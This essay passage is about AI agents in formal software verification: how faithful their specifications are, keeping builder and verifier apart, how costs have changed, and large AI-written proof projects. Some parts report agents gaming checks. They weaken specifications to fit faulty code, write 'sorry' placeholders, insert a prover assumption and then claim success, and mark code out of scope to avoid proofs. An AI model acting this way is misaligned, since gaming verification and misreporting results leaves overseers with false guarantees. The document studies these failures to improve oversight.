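An agent that sees faulty code may write the fault into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect programs and the original requirements, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should have made verification fail.

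Each model produced a valid specification that was judged faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications contained syntax errors or failed verification for another reason, so they did not lead to a false approval. But 33 incorrect programs passed with GPT-5.5's specifications, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro's and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini's. In more than half of these cases for each model, the specification followed the faulty code rather than just being too weak.

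The estimate of a quarter may be too low. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic classifier could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications and agreed only moderately with human judgements. The false approvals are more certain, because the verifier accepted programs that were known to be wrong.

Repeated repair can make specifications less faithful. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after one round of repair and then fell. When a proof fails, the agent has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and changing the specification may be the easier way to make the proof pass.

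Agents can also model a textbook design instead of the actual code, as Claude did with Etcd. *Specula* (2026), which uses AI agents to model existing systems, reports that the agents often choose textbook invariants even when the code departs from them by design.

More capable agents with good tools can do much better. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write specifications for 581 competition problems, then ran the specifications as programs on known right and wrong cases. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every case on 77.8% of the tasks, while other leading models did so on 51% to 58%. These are good results for difficult problems, but even the best model failed on more than a fifth of the tasks, so the specifications still need checking before anyone relies on a proof.

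### Separating the builder from the evidence

People who rely on tests can have a verifier with a fresh context write them. Sion and April add that the builder should not be able to configure or stop the verifier, and that the verifier should have nothing to gain from a release. The verifier reports faults but does not repair them, because if it did, it would be judging its own code.

Advocates of proof already have an independent checker, but they also need independence when someone writes the specification. Wang and colleagues had a model work out the conditions from the request before it used the code to write the full specification. This alone barely changed how often the model wrote faithful specifications for incorrect programs, but adding rounds of repair raised the share from 25% to 29%.

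A stricter arrangement would fix the main conditions before any agent sees the code. Another agent could add the loop invariants that the proof needs, but would not be allowed to change what the program must achieve. This resembles the advice for Lean that a trusted person should write the theorem in a separate file.

A team can use hidden tests to check a program or, as Agarwal and colleagues did, a specification. Their most useful cases included inputs that human competitors had devised to break other people's solutions. These inputs exposed weak specifications that the official tests had missed. But hidden tests can also require behaviour that the specification leaves open. In a pilot by Sion and April, such a test caused the only evaluation gap.

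A hidden test also loses some of its value each time the builder learns why its program failed. Sion and April's verifier therefore gives the builder an example of the failure and the rule it breaks, but not the test itself. Over many rounds, a builder could still fit its program to the examples, so a team should keep some tests for a final check.

### Who approves the specification

Both sides need a person to approve what the evidence should establish, whether that is a formal specification or a Verification Contract. But approval is not a reliable check by itself, because even experts can overlook subtle errors in a specification, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. Adding an AI judge is not enough either, since the one Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the failures their tests found.

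A verifier can make approval easier by listing open questions. In Sion and April's experiment, verifiers that worked from the specification alone listed at least one in 91% of runs. None of their lists included the question of whether an administrator may read every document, which Sion and April had used to illustrate an ambiguous requirement.

### Testing the specification with broken programs

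Another way to check a specification is to see whether it rejects programs known to be wrong. Yang and colleagues altered correct programs to produce ten wrong results for each of 164 small tasks. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification allowed the right results and could not prove that it allowed any of the wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed on only 28% of tasks.

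That low figure partly reflects how hard the proofs were. Even when experts had written the specifications, the best model succeeded on only 30% of tasks in proving that the specification allowed every correct result. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by running specifications as programs.

The hospital could do something similar by hand. The table shows whether three plausible rules for the account service would reject four broken versions of it.

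| Broken service | No two records share an identifier | A repeated request gets the same reply and changes nothing | The reply is a record stored under the requested identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a new record on every request | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |
| Refuses every request | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| Always returns the oldest patient's record | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
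| Erases all other records when it registers a new patient | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An agent could prove that the last service satisfies all three rules, so the specification needs another rule that registering one patient leaves every other record unchanged. Meijer added this kind of frame condition to his file-deletion example. A team that relies on tests can check whether its tests catch the same four services.

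The method works only for mistakes that somebody thinks to plant. If the agent that wrote the rules also chooses the broken programs, it may miss the same danger in both. A hospital should therefore ask its own staff what would harm patients, then have an agent build services that fail in those ways.

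## What proof costs now that AI can write it

The case for proportionate evidence depends partly on the price of proof. If a proof costs far more than a set of tests, a hospital has good reason to save proofs for its most dangerous software. AI agents now write most of the proof in many projects, which lowers the price, as Kleppmann predicted. But the hospital also has to pay for a specification and for upkeep, and those costs may not fall as fast.

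### What proof used to cost

The standard example of a labor-intensive proof is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's forecast, reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At 220 working days a year, the team verified about two lines of code per person per day.

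Amazon Web Services spent four years using Dafny to build a new authorization engine, which decides whether a user may carry out an action in Amazon's cloud. That is calendar time and includes writing the engine, so it doesn't show how much work the proof alone took.

Some proofs took much less work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler, about a third of seL4's ratio. According to Microsoft's *Project Everest*, EverCrypt, a library of cryptographic routines, took roughly three person-years. Its developers wrote 107,000 lines of code and proof in the F* language, and tools turned these into 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly. That comes to about 60 verified lines per person per day, or 30 times seL4's rate.

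The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because tools generated EverCrypt's final code and a cryptographic routine is probably easier to specify than a kernel. But they show how much the choice of baseline matters. A claim that AI has made proof ten times cheaper means little unless readers know the kind of software and what the proof covers.

Writing proofs used to take skill as well as time, and both were scarce. Dafny's solvers find much of a proof automatically, but programmers often still have to supply loop invariants and other annotations. According to the Dafny paper, these require a knowledge of logic that most software developers have never needed. Language models can now write many of these annotations.

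### What AI agents can now prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. In September 2025, models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 82% in Dafny. Solvers do more of the proving in Dafny and Verus, which probably explains part of the difference. These rates are now mainly of historical interest because agents now work on whole compiled programs rather than short exercises.

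Scores of this kind also depend on what counts as success. VeriBench, a benchmark from Stanford, gives the example of a Lean file that defines addition. The file compiles, passes two tests, and contains theorems with the right names, but the model has written "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, in place of each proof. A score based on how many files compile would count this file as a success.

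More recent models need little help even on long tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project to translate all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean and prove each translation correct. Models completed 97% of the statements unaided. People then solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem, which sells verification, estimates that the task would otherwise have taken three person-months.

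A tool derived the specifications for this project from the original text, so nobody had to write them by hand. That works only when a trusted original exists. A hospital could do something similar when moving its account service to another language, but not when writing its first such service.

### Turning crash tests into proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a much larger project with Theorem. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests by fuzzing.

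The fuzz tests supplied the specification. Each one is a small program that passes its input to part of a library and should never crash. The project turned the expected result into a statement about every input. If P is the compiled test program and x is an input, the theorem says:

**If x is smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally on x.**

"Exits normally" means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

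EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and that the work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. That is about 33 lines per instruction.

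A ratio like that was a rough guide to cost when people wrote proofs by hand, but it is a poor one now because nobody has to write or read these lines. The cost comes from the computing needed to find and check the proofs and the human work of setting up the project.

OpenNET reports that during the attempt to prove the libraries safe, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof attempt can therefore be worth the money even if it fails. Similarly, Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had an AI model formalise another Anthropic product in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model can guide fuzzing and other tests before anyone has proved anything about it.

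### What the crash proofs leave out

The theorem does not require any library to give the right answer. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the 239 test programs use.

They also describe a simplified computer, in which each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Most servers use other processors, so the compiled program that Claude verified is usually not the one people run. OpenNET adds that threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware can still cause failures.

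Claude had to patch some libraries before proving them correct, so anyone running an unpatched version doesn't have the guarantee. The 239 programs also exclude those for which Claude found no proof. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those programs, along with proofs for the libraries that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work. This is a useful precaution because both companies benefit if customers believe that AI has made proof practical.

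Two other parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. The project then compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. The proof could not have revealed these differences if the formal description contained them too.

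### Proofs about the program that actually runs

Engineers who verify compiled code do not have to trust the compiler or rewrite old software in a language designed for proof. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes extending this approach to x86, the type of processor in many PCs and servers. His company and a partner have published what he believes is the first machine-checked proof about an entire Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program that uses the standard C library. Leip says x86 instructions are much harder to model than RISC-V ones, so results for RISC-V will not carry over easily.

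Google DeepMind has proved stronger properties on Arm processors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a team of AI agents to libsignal, the software behind the Signal messaging app. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. This guarantee concerns the whole exchange between two users, and a program could violate it without crashing.

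The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that users have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. But the code in that program is unmodified, so proving it is much closer to proving the software people use than proving a separate model would be.

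### How much human time AI saves

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed cost figures. Philipp, who works for a German security company, supervised AI agents as they wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK. The software has about 78,000 lines, nearly all written by agents, and SPARK's prover proved 49,280 verification conditions. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

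Philipp's estimate that supervision took 20 to 40 times less time than verification by hand comes from one comparison, on FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a similar version. The agents needed about six hours of Philipp's time, which is 40 times less. If we also count the time he spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions, the ratio falls to about 20. FrodoKEM and two other components together took 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

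Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It also includes writing the code, which an agent could have done quickly without any proof, so it doesn't show how much the proof itself added. The saving also applies to a fairly weak guarantee. The agents proved full functional correctness for some simpler components, such as the AES encryption routines, but only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM and the TLS 1.3 software.

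These proofs missed some faults. The agent's FrodoKEM code always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs passed, but published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the SSH software, which secures remote logins, the agent swapped two fields when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof passed again, and the opening exchange with OpenSSH, another program, appeared to work. The mistake showed only when OpenSSH could not read the first encrypted packet.

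Philipp therefore credits the software's reliability to the combination of proof, published test values, trials with independent programs and human review. The agent also needed supervision. When it could not complete one proof, it inserted a command that made the prover assume the missing fact, then reported success. Philipp's instructions now forbid this, but the agent later avoided some proofs by marking code as outside the prover's scope. He could not ban that entirely because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to be marked this way.

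AI saved less time on a more mathematical task. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker prevents one part of a program from changing data that another part is still using. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, roughly four times as long. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas.

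### Proof for ordinary programming languages

Many makers of safety-critical software use Java, C or C++ and can't easily switch to Lean or Dafny. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a toolchain called FORGE that lets them keep writing Java. A language model turns a list of requirements into a Java program. Other tools extract formal models from the program and pass them to three verifiers:

- Dafny checks individual methods against their contracts.
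- FDR4, a model checker, examines how the program behaves as it moves from one state to another.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that the program cannot get stuck and that its invariants hold.

If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into instructions for the next attempt.

Wei and colleagues had a model write controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks, and revise them using feedback from verifiers. All 15 runs produced fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. Programs also kept failing verification when the model saw only compiler errors, so the improvement came from the verifiers' feedback and not just from the chance to try again.

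The controllers had only 220 to 618 lines, and FORGE accepts a restricted form of Java. The verifiers also check the extracted models instead of the program itself. Developers never have to read these models, which saves effort, but an error in the extraction could therefore go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues present the results as a promising step towards the evidence that aviation and industrial standards require, but the results don't amount to certification.

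### When a proof is worth its price

A simple rule can show how much a lower price matters. Let C be the extra cost of a proof, p₀ the probability of a serious failure without it, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss if the failure happens. On average, the proof is worth buying if:

**C < (p₀ − p₁) × L**

Dividing by the drop in probability gives the smallest loss that justifies the proof:

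**L = C / (p₀ − p₁)**

Suppose a proof adds $50,000 to the cost of a program and reduces the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.1%. The threshold is $50,000 divided by 0.009, or about $5.6 million. If the whole cost of the proof fell to a tenth, the threshold would fall to about $560,000, and many more programs would qualify. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions, all invented for illustration.

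| Assumption | Extra cost | Chance of failure without and with proof | Smallest loss that justifies the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50,000 | 1% and 0.1% | $5.6 million |
| The whole cost falls tenfold | $5,000 | 1% and 0.1% | $0.56 million |
| Only the cost of writing the proof falls tenfold | $23,000 | 1% and 0.1% | $2.6 million |
| Half the risk comes from wrong requirements | $50,000 | 1% and 0.5% | $10 million |
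| Good tests have already removed most of the risk | $50,000 | 0.2% and 0.1% | $50 million |
| The same tests, and the whole cost falls tenfold | $5,000 | 0.2% and 0.1% | $5 million |
| Attackers make failure ten times as likely | $50,000 | 10% and 0.1% | $0.51 million |

The third row assumes that $30,000 of the original $50,000 was spent on writing the proof and $20,000 on the specification, review and upkeep. Cutting the cost of the proof to a tenth reduces the total only to $23,000. Even if the proof were free, the threshold would still be $2.2 million.

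The rows on testing support the advocates of proportionate evidence. A hospital should compare proof with the best cheaper alternative, not with doing nothing. If tests have already removed most of the risk, proof is worth its price only if it is very cheap or the possible loss is very large. The last row supports the advocates of formal proof. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. If that makes an attack on unproved code ten times as likely to succeed, it lowers the threshold for using proof about as much as a tenfold fall in its price would.

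The rule depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate for rare failures. If a team overestimates the drop by a factor of ten, its threshold will be ten times too low, which is enough to cancel out AI's entire effect on the price in this example. It makes sense to try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. A company that sells an account service pays for the proof, but patients bear much of the harm if their records get mixed up, so a company that considers only its own losses will buy too little proof. With a shared library, one proof can protect everyone who uses the same version. If a failure would cost each of 1,000 hospitals $10,000, the combined loss would be $10 million, well above the threshold in the starting example, even though no single hospital would pay for the proof.

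### Why the rest of the cost may fall more slowly

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Specifying the three controllers in FORGE took 23, 51 and 81 separate requirements, or about one for every 8 to 12 lines of Java. All three systems came from published sources, but Wei and colleagues still had to write the structured requirements themselves, which they describe as a substantial task.

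Reading a specification takes time too. If an expert could check 200 lines an hour, the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take 130 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. Part of that work only has to be done once, since the rules describing the processor can be reused for other programs, but the statements about what Signal should guarantee apply only to Signal.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points to the expense of checking what a proof covers, which nobody used to count. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, other experts reviewed it, and people built further systems on top, so readers could usually assume that the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, so experts can no longer give every project that attention.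 Each buyer then has to do the checking or pay somebody who can.

Specifications can take little work to write when a suitable source already exists. The fuzz tests and the logic textbook provided one, and an old version of a program may too. Much of the recent progress comes from projects that had such a source, so they are an uncertain guide to how much work it takes to prove something new. For the account service, an agent could quickly state that the program never crashes, but specifying the rule about newborns would still require talking to the maternity ward.

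The work of maintaining proofs is harder to predict. AI agents can repair proofs when code changes, as Claude did for the Move borrow checker, so the human work may fall sharply. But a proof about compiled code applies to only one build. If engineers change a line or update the compiler, the compiled program is different and needs a new proof, or at least a new check. A full run of the prover on Philipp's software takes hours, which is acceptable before a release but not before each of the thousands of changes that a large company may merge in a day.

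Code quality also affects how much work it takes to maintain a proof. Philipp's agent copied much of the FrodoKEM logic for each version instead of writing it once. The duplicates passed the prover, but engineers who later change that logic will have to update every copy and its proof.

### Software that still resists proof

Program size remains an obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer choice for verification projects, though still expensive, and those above a million lines as much riskier. One reason is that proofs about separate functions have to fit together. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models' success at verification fell by 92% when a proof had to connect several functions. The drop is probably smaller now, because newer agents have verified much larger programs, but every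 connection still needs a precise statement of what each part relies on.

Programs with many threads or servers are hard to prove correct for a different reason. The number of possible orders of events grows very quickly, and the crash proofs avoided this problem by allowing only one thread. Engineers have proved concurrent systems correct before, so it can be done, but it takes a lot of work.

Philipp's proofs also did not cover timing leaks like the one in de Moura's TLS example. Instead, he tested the agent's code with two measuring tools and accepted it only after it passed both. He lists proving timing properties as a useful next step, but that would require a model of how long the processor's instructions take as well as what they compute.

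User interfaces are the hardest part of software to prove correct. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, because no formula defines what makes a seat good. Philipp met the same limit when his agents built a messaging app with a graphical display. The agents could prove that parts of the display code were free of run-time errors, but no proof could show that the interface was smooth or pleasant to look at.

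This doesn't rule out proving selected facts about an interface, such as that a button always saves the form. But for the hospital, the account service may be the easy part. A receptionist who sees two patients called Maria Garcia on the screen can still choose the wrong one. The hospital can learn whether the screen makes that mistake likely only by watching people use it.
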